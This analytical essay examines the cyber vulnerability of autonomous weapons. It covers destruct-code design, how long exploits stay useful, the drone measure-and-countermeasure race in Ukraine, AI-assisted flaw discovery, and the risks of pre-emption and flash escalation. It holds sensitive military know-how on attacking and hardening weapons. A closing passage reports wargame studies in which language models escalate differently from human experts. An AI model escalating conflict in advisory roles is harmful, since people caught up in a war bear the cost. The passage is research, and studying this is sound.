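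Enemies regularly recover loitering munitions but almost never recover a nuclear missile, so capture is a bigger problem for the munitions. Frankel's missile would store an exact copy of its destruct code, which anyone who took the missile apart might find. A munition can instead store a number calculated from the code by a function that is practically impossible to reverse. When a code arrives, the munition repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone who reads its memory can therefore learn how it checks a code, but can't practically work out the correct one.

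The designer can also limit the orders the link accepts. If the only one is "stop", an enemy who steals the code can defeat the weapon but can't divert it, seize it or turn it against the owner's troops. The drawback is that the owner can't send it to a new target. The weapon only has to receive signals, not transmit them, so the link doesn't reveal its position.

Whether a stop-only link is worthwhile depends on how much the weapons' owner values restraint. In an invented example, a state launches 1,000 munitions with a link that can only be used to stop them. There is a 2% chance that the enemy has stolen all the codes and stops every munition, so the state loses 20 munitions on average. It regrets 1% of the launches, or ten, and 70% of its orders to stop get through, so it prevents seven wrongful strikes. It therefore loses about three munitions for each strike it prevents. Many governments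 would accept that, but one that doesn't mind killing civilians would not. The calculation assumes that a munition continues its attack if it receives no signal, since otherwise the enemy could stop it by jamming alone.

Russia's Geran-5 K5-K, a small cruise missile, carries image navigation, inertial sensors, a direction-sensitive antenna and a modem for a mesh network. It can apparently complete its mission without the modem, but mesh links let operators adjust a drone's flight path during an attack. Any link that brings data into a weapon is a possible route for a cyber attack, and Russia accepts that risk. An owner that accepts it can hardly claim that a receiver for a single order to stop would be too dangerous.

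### Does it matter that no weapon is invulnerable?

Vignard writes in one passage of the UNIDIR paper that "all systems have exploitable vulnerabilities", but in another says only that a completely invulnerable system is unlikely. The second claim is easier to defend, because HACMS showed that designers can prove that a small program is free of whole classes of flaw. But a weapon also has sensors, hardware and suppliers, and no proof covers all of them.

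A target needs time to exploit a flaw. The K5-K has a range of 1,000 km and cruises at more than 450 km/h, so it normally flies for less than about two and a quarter hours. In the test the GAO described in 2018, two people needed a day to take full control of a weapon system, and the HACMS attackers failed after six weeks. Nearly all attackers would run out of time if they had to start when the weapon took off.

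Most attackers don't have to start then, because they can prepare on wreckage or stolen code. An attack therefore has to meet two conditions:

- preparation takes less time than the owner takes to change the software
- carrying out the attack takes less time than the weapon stays within reach

Suppose an attack takes six weeks to prepare and ten seconds to carry out. If the weapon's owner replaces the vulnerable software every month, the attack is never ready in time, but if the owner replaces it only once a year, the attack works for the remaining 46 weeks of the year. The weapon's flight time hardly matters in either case. As AI tools shorten the preparation, owners have to update more often to get the same protection.

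If the crew create a key just before launch, an attacker has only the length of the mission to steal or break it. That is hard during a two-hour flight, but much easier if the weapon patrols at sea for months, because even six weeks of work would fit into a single mission. Vignard asks whether the owner of such a weapon could repair it remotely, recall it or at least shut it down. Each of these would require a communications link.

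## Whether attack and defence have become an arms race

An owner who changes a weapon's software every month forces the enemy to keep preparing new attacks, and each new attack gives the owner a reason to change the weapon again. Vignard predicted such an arms race in 2017, writing that hardened weapons would "inevitably" lead to more sophisticated cyber operations and that there were no international rules to slow the process.

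Three years later the Defense Science Board proposed a way for the Pentagon to organize for such a race. It modelled the proposal on the specialists who work on stealth, some of whom make aircraft harder to detect while others look for ways to detect them. The Board wanted a senior official for counter-autonomy who had the same authority as the leaders of the autonomy programmes but was separate from them, to ensure independent thinking. The American effort was very lopsided at the time, and the Board struggled to find any programmes for countering autonomous systems apart from defences against drones.

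Stealth is a better model for how this competition is organized than for how fast it moves, because an air force can't easily change the shape of an aircraft it has already built, whereas a drone maker can change the software in its next batch.

### What would count as an arms race

In an arms race over control of drones, each side changes its designs or spending because of what the other has done. If the race is developing fast, the time between a measure and the countermeasure to it should also get shorter. Both sides could buy more drones without being in such a race. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million in 2025, but much of that growth would have happened without any jamming, because Ukraine was short of artillery shells.

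Vignard's prediction is narrower because it covers cyber operations, not electronic warfare. An arms race over jamming in Ukraine would therefore not prove it right.

### From jamming to cable and mesh radio

By 2023 Russia had about one major jamming system for every 10 km of front, and Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. These estimates come from the British think tank RUSI, as reported in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*. Jamming did not cause all the losses. At that rate, Ukraine had to replace about 120,000 drones a year to keep the same number in service.

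Ukrainian developers responded with radios that change frequency. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes control radios, adapted from civilian designs, that warn the pilot of jamming, switch channels automatically and carry spare receivers. They resisted Russian jamming remarkably well. In theory an enemy could predict the frequency changes and send false signals, but Russian forces seemed much better at drowning out signals than at imitating them. In November 2025, *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) described the two sides as still trying intensely to outmanoeuvre each other over frequencies.

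Russia went further by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. It was the first to use first-person-view drones of this kind, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025). From August 2024 it used many of them against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into Russia's Kursk region. The Atlantic Council says the drones contributed to Ukraine losing 25% more vehicles than Russia there, many of them supply trucks, and helped make Ukraine's position unsustainable. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025.

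Ukraine copied the idea. The Odessa Journal dates the country's mass production of fibre-optic drones to 2025, when the armed forces received 374,000. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that they received more than 92% of that number in under four months of 2026. Average monthly deliveries therefore rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000. Vivdych reported that by September 2026 these drones made up 70% of those the National Guard used, up from about a fifth.

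Even so, supply was short. An officer in a National Guard brigade told Ukrainska Pravda in January that the state directly met at most about a third of units' demand (*Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026). The maker of the Knyaz Vandal, a Russian model, claimed that Russia was producing up to 50,000 of them a month.

The switch to cable is the best evidence of an arms race in design. A cable limits a drone's range, height and ability to manoeuvre, so few pilots would want one if their radios worked reliably. Engineers on both sides have since been reducing these drawbacks. Wiggins (2026) describes how Russian technicians fill the empty middle of the cable spool with explosives, while Ukrainians use it for electronics. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the company now sells 100 km reels in Russia.

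A control cable still can't reach Kyiv from Russia, so the contest over long-range drones is still about radio. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how the Geran, the Russian-built version of the Shahed, has changed. In November 2023 one turned up with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail, probably so that operators could see where drones were being lost and route later ones around those places. In the summer of 2025 Russia began fitting Gerans with mesh radios, and by early 2026 every series had them. Ukraine then built its jamming network over Kyiv.

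*Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) reports from a visit to Kyiv in the autumn of 2025 that Ukrainian developers had responded to jamming by using software to guide some drones through the last part of their flight. On 2 December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026).

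### How long an answer takes

Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American think tank, estimated that each cycle of new drones and new defences takes between two weeks and three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said it typically takes a few months and occasionally a few weeks. Both estimates appear in an article by CEPA, a Washington think tank. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) says that cycles often last weeks.

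The changes with known dates mostly took longer:

| Measure | Answer | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine intercepts 97% of Gerans, May 2024 | Redesigned antenna on the Geran, by January 2025 | Up to 8 months |
| Russian fibre-optic drones in Kursk, August 2024 | Ukrainian mass production of similar drones, 2025 | 5 to 16 months |
| Mesh radio on Gerans, summer 2025 | Jamming network over Kyiv, by 2 November 2026 | 14 to 17 months |
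| Jamming network over Kyiv, by 2 November 2026 | Attack with autonomous guidance, 2 December 2026 | About 1 month |

The estimates and the table probably measure different things. Kirichenko's example of a quick change is Russian crews experimenting with frequencies, which they can do with equipment they already have. A new antenna or cable spool has to be designed and produced. The third interval also overstates Ukraine's delay, because remotely controlled drones threatened much of the country before they reached Kyiv. If the interval is counted from April 2026, when reports described them reaching the capital, Ukraine took about seven months to respond.

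The last interval was no more than a month because Russia's engineers had already developed most of their response. Kryzhanivska says that Russia began developing autonomous guidance in 2023.

CSIS reports that on 15 October 2025 Ukraine shot down a Geran whose satellite receiver the factory had installed a week earlier. That shows how quickly a finished design can reach the battlefield, but not how long the design took.

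The Geran's antennas are the best test of whether the cycle is getting shorter. The more elements an antenna has, the more jammers Ukraine needs to overcome it. The Geran had four elements in mid-2023 and eight, arranged in a ring, by January 2025. A version with 16 appeared by March, another arrangement of 16 about three months later, and a Russian-made version with 16 by the end of the year. The changes came much faster in early 2025, then slowed again. The number of elements quadrupled and then stayed at 16, although CSIS calls the growth exponential.

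CSIS also says that the antennas followed improvements in Ukrainian jamming, but it gives dates only for the Russian changes. A 2024 Russian technical report gives some support for a link, because it attributed the high interception rate to a flaw in an earlier eight-element antenna and recommended the ring.

Both sides have clearly changed their designs in response to each other. There is much less evidence that these changes are accelerating. The pace also varies along the front. A volunteer pilot told Matlack and colleagues that outdated drones were still useful in quieter sectors.

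### Does jamming lead to autonomy?

Every successful attack on a radio link makes weapons that work without one more attractive. Sweijs and colleagues call the disruption of radio and satellite signals the "primary driver" of AI-enabled drones in Ukraine. They base this largely on interviews with 28 people, including soldiers, officials and technology scouts. These people had good reason to know, but they may also have wanted to promote Ukrainian technology.

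The economics support them. According to Matlack and colleagues, press reports usually put the cost of a first-person-view drone at $500. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that half of the drones hit their targets when nobody jams them, and that jammed drones always miss. Suppose also that software for the last stage of flight adds $100 to the cost of each drone and lets half of the jammed drones perform as if they had not been jammed.

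If the defender jams 10% of the drones, each hit costs the attacker about $1,110 without the software and $1,260 with it. If the defender jams 60%, each hit costs $2,500 without it and about $1,710 with it. The software saves money when jamming affects more than about 29% of the drones, so a defender who buys more jammers may be giving the attacker a reason to automate.

But the most common answer to jamming at the front has been a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control until impact. The National Guard raised its share of fibre-optic drones from 20% to 70%, which reduced its reliance on vulnerable radios without letting machines choose their own targets. Russia has used both cables and autonomous targeting on the same type of drone, the Molniya. The Molniyas that flew to Zaporizhzhia in July had no antennas and chose their own targets, while NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya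 drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Russia stepped up its use of Molniyas on cables in November.

Jamming encourages more autonomy the earlier in the flight it cuts the link between pilot and drone. Small jammers around trenches encourage last-stage guidance, because a drone that loses contact a kilometre from a tank only has to follow a target that a person has already chosen. Networks that cover a whole city, such as Kyiv's, encourage full autonomy, because the drone may lose contact before anyone can see the target, and its software then has to find one.

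Jamming can't be the only reason for the move to autonomy, either. Russia started work on autonomous guidance about two years before it put mesh radios on its Gerans, so Kyiv's network may have sped up the use of that guidance but did not prompt the work. Armed forces also want autonomy because pilots are scarce, and software that replaces some of a drone's crew is useful even without jamming.

### Where the defenders turn next

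If a drone has no radio link, the defender has to attack something else. The Lowy Institute says that fibre-optic drones have severely limited the effect of electronic warfare and are harder to detect. Both sides in Ukraine have mostly turned to physical force. RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025) describes how Russia's Rubikon unit hunts the people who fly Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian troops put up nets to catch Rubikon's drones.

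Hunting the crews works against drones on short cables because their pilots have to be nearby. It is much less useful against an autonomous weapon, whose crew could launch it from hundreds of kilometres away and leave before it arrives.

To defend against long-range drones, Ukraine has built interceptors, which are small drones that chase and destroy other drones. By the end of last winter, interceptors accounted for about 30% of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed, according to Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*. Russia responded by escalating to faster, jet-powered drones (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). These arrived in larger numbers just as Ukraine was getting closer to managing the slower ones, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*.

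By late September Ukraine was destroying 55% of the jet drones. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's statement that Russian internal documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. If the documents are genuine, Russia plans to spend heavily on this contest, but more to counter interceptors than jammers.

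Jamming still matters at long range. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian Air Force official said publicly in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralize nearly half of the Geran drones in some night attacks. But if a weapon navigates and finds its target by camera, the defender can interfere with its control mainly by deceiving its sensors or compromising its software before launch.

Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that autonomous weapons may favour defenders, who can shape the surroundings in which the weapons have to work. A defender can put out decoys, change the lighting or block a road long before the weapon arrives, which is a reason to expect more deception.

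Vignard expected hardening to lead to better cyber operations, but in Ukraine it has more often led to interceptors, nets and attacks on crews. The word "inevitably" was too strong, because a defender who can no longer jam a drone cheaply can switch to whatever other method is cheapest. Hackers did attack Russia's drone firmware and a drone maker in 2025, but there is no public evidence that they did so because other methods had stopped working. Successful cyber operations are often secret, so Vignard may yet turn out to be right about them, but the publicly visible arms race is mainly electronic and physical.

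### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Software that finds flaws automatically could make cyber operations more competitive with interceptors. Vignard describes an early demonstration, DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines had to find and repair flaws in their own code within seconds while looking for flaws in their opponents'. The team behind the winner, Mayhem, later received a Pentagon contract to look for flaws in military software.

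AI systems have since become far more capable at both attack and defence, as shown by the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 and by Claude Code's compiler proofs. Neither result involved a weapon, but a drone's owner could use similar tools to check its code, and an enemy could use them to search for flaws in code recovered from the wreckage.

A simple model helps to show who gains. In Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, an attacker and a defender search the same software for *zero-days*, flaws that its makers don't know about and so can't repair. Here the attacker is the weapon's target and the defender is its owner. If the software has N flaws, the target finds A of them and the owner finds D, then on average

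- flaws the target can use = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The fraction (N − D) ÷ N is the share of flaws the owner has missed. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides put in the same effort. If each finds two, the target can use 1.6 on average, because the owner will usually have missed most of what the target found. If each finds five, the target can use 2.5 on average. As each finds more than five, the number the target can use falls, reaching zero when both have found all ten.

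Growing investment therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect better automated tools to have the same effect, because they too increase the number of flaws each side finds. They add that two automated tools may find the same flaws more often than two people would, which would help the defender. They consider the overall short-term effect of better tools ambiguous.

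The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent and that no new flaws appear. But a maker that releases new drone software every few weeks also introduces new flaws, and the defender wins in the long run only by finding them faster than programmers add them. The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the owner knows about it, which is the least plausible assumption for weapons.

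*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how critical infrastructure can go without repairs for years or decades because the systems have to run without interruption, their developers have gone out of business, or they need old software to work with other equipment. All three problems could affect weapons. A radar on constant duty is hard to switch off, and a missile may outlast the company that wrote its software. Testing an upgrade to an older weapon can take a year or more, so an AI system that finds and repairs a flaw in an afternoon may not save the owner much time.

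The effect of slow repairs is easy to add to the model. Suppose that repairs have reached only half of the owner's weapons:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable flaws per weapon if repairs are immediate | Usable flaws per weapon if half the weapons still need repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

The target's advantage disappears as the tools improve if repairs are immediate, but keeps growing if they are slow. In the last row, half of the weapons have no usable flaws and the other half have all ten. Finding the same flaws as the enemy also no longer protects the owner, because knowing about a flaw doesn't remove it from a munition in a sealed container.

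The model leaves out one advantage for owners, who can search the original code for flaws before the first launch, while an enemy usually has to steal a copy or recover one from wreckage. If an owner uses the best available tools before release, the enemy may find few flaws left. But this depends on owners doing the work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the same point about companies, which have to actually invest heavily in defence to get the benefit.

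*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is very useful to decide whether attack or defence has the overall advantage. For autonomous weapons, a single answer would hide a large difference between owners. If a state fires its drones within weeks of building them, it can fix a flaw in the next batch, and the vulnerable drones will soon be gone. But a state that stores thousands of munitions for a future war will still own the vulnerable ones years later, and better AI tools will give its enemies more flaws to exploit unless it learns to repair them faster.

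## Effects on the incentive to strike first and to escalate

A state with a working exploit against its enemy's autonomous weapons has a reason to use it before the enemy fixes the flaw. If the enemy fears such an exploit, it has a reason to launch its weapons while it still controls them. In a crisis, each might attack because it expects the other to. *Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling*, distinguish it from *deterrence stability*, which weakens when new technology leads states to build up their arms and adopt more aggressive postures.

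No two states that rely heavily on autonomous weapons have yet faced each other in a crisis, so the evidence comes mainly from wargames about nuclear command systems and remotely piloted drones. Some of the best-known arguments are based on reasoning alone.

### Exploits that expire

Vignard writes that a zero-day exploit is "worthless once announced, discovered or used". The owner may also remove the flaw by accident in a routine update. If the chance of repair is 10% a month, the exploit has a 28% chance of still working after a year (0.9^12). It lasts ten months on average, which happens to match the estimate for ordinary software flaws that Vignard quotes.

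Waiting a year therefore destroys most of the exploit's value. But this is a reason to start a war only if the state expects one anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war would cost the state 60 units if the exploit works and 100 if it doesn't. Attacking now costs 60. Waiting costs nothing if peace holds, but if war comes, the average cost depends on s, the chance that the exploit has survived. Attacking now is cheaper if

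- chance of war × (100 − 40 × s) > 60

| Situation | Chance that the exploit survives | Attacking now is cheaper if the chance of war is above |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting a year | 28% | 68% |
| Waiting two weeks | 95% | 97% |
| Waiting two weeks while the owner changes keys and software | 50% | 75% |

In this example, attacking early has an advantage only if exploits can expire. If they expire at the ordinary rate, a two-week crisis adds very little pressure to attack early, because the exploit will almost certainly still work when the crisis ends. The pressure rises if the owner responds to the crisis by replacing its software. This is a sensible precaution, but an enemy who expects it has a reason to attack before the replacement. The owner can avoid signalling a replacement during a crisis by changing software on a fixed schedule in peacetime.

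The argument also assumes that the state can't replace the exploits it loses. A state that finds new exploits as fast as its enemy fixes the old vulnerabilities loses little by waiting. Jammers and decoys also become less effective over time, but a state doesn't have to start a war to use them, because it can wait until the enemy's weapons arrive. There is no direct evidence that a government has ever attacked because an exploit was losing its effectiveness.

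### Strong forces that an enemy can hack

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that digital technology makes armed forces both stronger and easier to cripple. Her example in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, is the radar of the SA-3, an old Soviet air defence missile. With the original radar, the missile has an advertised 50% chance of destroying its target. A digital upgrade raises that to between 72% and 99%, partly because the radar can receive targets from a network. But an enemy can attack the network and the new software, and crews who rely on automatic displays may lose the skill to notice a deception.

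Schneider calls this the *capability/vulnerability paradox*. A weaker state facing a strong digital force has a reason to strike first, because it will probably lose unless it cripples its opponent's network. The stronger state knows this and can't fight well without its network, so it has a reason to destroy the weaker state's means of attack before the weaker state uses them. Schneider draws a parallel with Japan, which depended on imported oil for its navy and attacked Pearl Harbor after the United States cut off its supply.

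The paradox applies poorly to an autonomous weapon without a link. In Schneider's account, the most fragile force is one that can no longer fight without its network, but a Molniya needs no network after launch. Autonomy could therefore make a strong force less tempting to attack.

Shared software could restore the temptation to strike first. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (March 2026), Schneider argues that access to a flaw inside many different weapons, for example through their semiconductors, is more dangerous to stability than hacking one type of bomber or submarine. A state with such access might risk a first strike, confident that its enemy could not hit back. She considers this the most difficult kind of attack, because getting into the supply chain takes years. She is writing about nuclear weapons, but a fleet of autonomous weapons that all run one program has the same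 weakness.

The stronger state's side of the paradox is less convincing when the threat is a cyber attack, because bombing can destroy a missile launcher but can't remove malicious code already in a munition. The stronger state might still want to launch its weapons before the enemy activates the code. But if it doesn't know which weapons contain the code, it could start a war and find that half of its weapons don't work.

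The 2016 paper supports the paradox with reasoning, analogies and single cases. In *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions*, Schneider refers more cautiously to "potential pockets of dangerous instability", which depend on how much a force relies on the technology and how easily an enemy can exploit it. The 2016 paper also rates a moderately capable force with few vulnerabilities as the most stable kind, which implies that a state could reduce this instability by accepting somewhat weaker weapons that keep working under attack.

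### Threats that nobody can show

States usually deter attacks by letting the enemy know what they can do. A government can parade its missiles without making them less dangerous, but if it demonstrates an exploit, the enemy can repair the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that this need for secrecy could make war more likely in a nuclear crisis. They write that offensive cyber operations are "better used than threatened", while the opposite is true of nuclear weapons.

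Secrecy can prevent a settlement. In a hypothetical dispute, states A and B both want a territory worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. A believes it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 60 from a war (70 − 10) and won't settle for less. But B has a secret exploit that reduces A's chance to 40%, so B expects 50 from a war (60 − 10) and will offer A no more than 50.

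| What B does | Least A will accept | Most B will offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the exploit secret | 60 | 50 | No settlement |
| Shows it, and A can't repair the flaw | 30 | 50 | Settlement possible |
| Shows it, and A repairs the flaw | 60 | 80 | Settlement possible, but B keeps only 20 to 40 |

If A would repair the flaw, B does better by fighting with its secret exploit, which gives it 50 on average, than by revealing it and settling for 40 or less. Both states would prefer a settlement of, say, 45 for A and 55 for B, but B can't safely convince A to accept one. This is the *commitment problem*. B would have to reveal its advantage to justify its terms, but A could then remove that advantage by repairing the flaw, and A can't credibly promise not to.

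Lindsay, in *Digital Strangelove*, adds that such options are so highly classified that the officials who should coordinate on them struggle to do so. A government's diplomats might therefore negotiate without knowing about the exploit its generals are counting on. Soper, in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, puts the argument into a formal model based on the game of chicken, in which one or both players may be able to sabotage the other's missiles before launch. Researchers can use such a model to test whether the reasoning is consistent, but not whether governments reason that way.

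The commitment problem is weaker for many counter-control operations. Ukraine announced its jamming network over Kyiv, and knowing about the network did not allow Russia to remove it, although Russia did look for ways around it. Slow repairs also weaken the problem. If a state opens its sealed munitions containers only once a year, an enemy could reveal a flaw in the munitions during a two-week crisis and still exploit it. This case is in the second row of the table, where a settlement is possible.

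B would still have to convince A that it has an exploit. A state without one could make the same claim, and A can't check it unless B reveals enough to help A fix the flaw. B might show A an old exploit that no longer works, which would prove that B's hackers are skilled but not that they can get into A's current weapons.

### What players did with an exploit

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that tested several of these ideas with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and sent in security forces. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Sessions lasted about three hours and took place online and at universities, military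 colleges and other places in several countries.

The researchers randomly gave teams different information about cyber attacks on nuclear command systems. Some teams had an exploit against the neighbour's system, some learned that the neighbour had one against theirs, some had both an exploit and a vulnerability, and some had neither. They described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words. In both cases, the attack would probably work and stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew for how long.

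| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and every team that used them in the second had an exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to roughly six teams with only an exploit and three with both. If nuclear use had nothing to do with exploits, the chance that all nine teams would have one is about 1 in 700. The other differences are less reliable. The difference between six teams and three could easily be due to chance, and a gap as large as the one in nuclear alerts would occur by chance about one time in five.

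Players seem to have trusted their own exploit more than they feared the neighbour's, even though the two were described in matching terms. In the second crisis, a little over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Exploits also encouraged other kinds of attack. Of the 43 teams that explicitly planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyber attack on its command system, and 19 of those 39 combined it with air strikes or other military action.

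This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's fear that a temporary advantage in cyberspace will lead to attacks elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the decay of exploits, because every team with an exploit received the same warning that it might not last. The game also could not test whether strong or weak states are more likely to strike first, since the two states were equally strong.

Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit a worst case, and say such an attack is unlikely to be possible unless a state has a highly centralized command system with few backups. Only about 15% of players described themselves as cyber experts and 16% as nuclear experts. Nobody played the neighbour, so teams never had to deal with a response to their plans.

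Compared with an exploit against nuclear weapons, one that disables an enemy's drones should give an attacker less confidence that the enemy can't retaliate, because the enemy's nuclear weapons would still work. But it would also be much less frightening to use, so governments might use it sooner.

### Doubt about one's own weapons

The teams with only a vulnerability behaved more cautiously than the theory of pre-emption predicts. They had the most reason to fear losing their nuclear weapons, yet none used them. In surveys, 60% of these players said after the first crisis that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the second. Some explained that they weren't sure their weapons would work. Schneider and colleagues found no plan in which a team gave fear of a cyber attack as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

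Doubt about whether its weapons will work can discourage a government from attacking. Suppose a government will attack only if it has at least a 60% chance of winning. It has a 75% chance if its autonomous weapons work, so it attacks if it is sure that they will. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the enemy can disable them, and that it would then have only a 20% chance of winning, its overall chance falls to 58.5% (0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 20%), and it does not attack.

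This only requires the weapon's owner to believe that a working exploit might exist, even if the target doesn't have one. Maschmeyer describes this kind of doubt. Every published test in which hackers break into a weapon may add a little to it.

Hackers, too, may hold back when they doubt that an attack will work. Schneider points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that attackers are less sure of the result when a force has many separate parts and several ways to pass on orders. They need a different exploit for each kind of weapon, and can't be confident that all the exploits will work on the same day. Running several versions of the software therefore protects an owner's weapons and makes a first strike against them less attractive.

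Evidence from outside nuclear wargames supports the same conclusion. Schneider's article reviews collections of real cyber incidents, studies of cyber operations in wars, wargames and survey experiments, and finds that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. Researchers have suggested several reasons, including that these operations do limited physical damage and provoke only a weak emotional reaction. However, most of the incidents did not involve a successful attack on an important weapon, so they may not predict what would happen after one.

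Doubt restrained teams that were unsure whether they could attack, but it doesn't always have that effect. A government that doubts its warning systems may be unable to tell whether it is under attack. Schneider considers cyber attacks that corrupt data more dangerous than those that switch something off, because operators may stop trusting all the information they receive. For autonomous weapons, a flaw in the drones is therefore less worrying than one in the radar network that commanders use to locate enemy drones.

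It is also a problem if one side doubts its weapons and the other is sure of its exploit, because the confident side sees an opportunity to attack while the other holds back. In the wargame, the group that had an exploit and believed itself safe from attack used nuclear weapons most often.

### Giving up control to keep it from the enemy

Because they feared hacking, many vulnerable teams planned to automate the launch of nuclear weapons or to *predelegate* it, meaning that they would authorize lower-ranking commanders in advance to launch. One team that had both an exploit and a vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so an enemy who hacked that system only to prevent a launch could have caused one.

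The players did this because predelegation can discourage a first strike. An enemy gains much less by hacking the central command system if retaliation doesn't depend on it. That team planned to tell the neighbour about its new orders for the same reason. But a commander who can launch without permission can also launch because of a false alarm, so predelegation makes an accidental war more likely.

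Owners of autonomous weapons would face a similar choice. A commander with a reliable link can send munitions to circle over an area and wait before naming a target. If the commander expects the enemy to jam the link within the hour, he or she has to give the weapons their orders before launch, and those orders may have to be broad enough to cover events that haven't happened yet. The commander might also launch sooner. Either decision makes the force harder to disable, but the commander loses the chance to call the weapons back.

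Ellison and colleagues list four other ways to make sure a nuclear force can retaliate: having too many weapons to destroy, hiding them, moving them and protecting them physically. Most of these suit cheap drones well. An owner with 10,000 munitions in 200 warehouses has little reason to launch early for fear of losing one warehouse, although dispersal doesn't help against a flaw that all the munitions share.

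The wargame is good evidence that intelligent people consider predelegation when they fear losing control, but much weaker evidence that governments would adopt it, because a team can predelegate by writing one sentence in its plan. A real government would have to persuade its armed forces, change its procedures and accept the continuing risk.

### Conflicts too fast for people to stop

Vignard warns that two sides' automated weapons could start a "flash conflict" by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene, much as the booksellers' pricing programs drove up the price of a textbook. An enemy could also deliberately set off such a conflict with a cyber operation.

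The risk of escalation depends on how strongly each system reacts. Suppose two automated forces face each other across a border, and each takes five seconds to answer a shot. If each shot provokes an average of 1.2 shots in return, a single shot leads to a round of about 80 shots two minutes later (1.2^24), and the rounds keep growing. If each shot provokes an average of only 0.8, the exchange ends after an average of five shots, including the first (1 ÷ 0.2). A small increase in the number of return shots can therefore turn a brief incident into a battle, and an enemy could cause that increase by making the sensors register attackers that aren't there.

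Designers can guard against this with an automatic version of Scharre's circuit breakers, which would limit how many shots a system may fire before a person has to approve more. But an enemy could then use up the permitted shots with false targets. A warship's missile defence system may also have to fire several times within seconds, so its owner would hesitate to set a low limit.

The one-way drones in Ukraine are not set up to behave like this. People decide when to launch them, and the Molniyas that reached Zaporizhzhia carried no system for responding to enemy fire. The systems that could most plausibly start a flash conflict are automated defences and software that chooses responses for a whole force. Vignard also mentions a reported American programme called MonsterMind. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, said it might come to include automatic counterattacks against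 the source of malicious software, and warned that a mistake by such a system could start a war.

The main experimental evidence is a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020), in which the speed of autonomous systems led to *inadvertent escalation*. This means a side acts deliberately but doesn't intend to escalate the conflict, whereas in *accidental escalation* the event itself is unintended (NDU Press, 2023). To show resolve, players also changed how autonomous their systems were. This is risky, since RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

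RAND calls its study exploratory and draws its findings from a single game. The game shows how such a conflict might happen, but not how likely one is or how much of the escalation was due to speed. A better test would run the same crisis many times and change only how fast the machines respond. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes "flash wars" as a common theme in the work of the many analysts who have warned about the danger, but repeated warnings are not additional evidence for it.

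More recent experiments study language models, which could advise commanders or direct large groups of weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports that such models and 107 national security experts behaved differently in a wargame. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* disputes the theory that models escalate because their training texts contain much more reasoning about escalation than about calming a crisis. Its test runs suggest that the goals set by the game matter more, but they both removed specific goals and let the models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, so either change could explain the result. The article covers only three cases with a few runs each, and notes that these can't settle the question.

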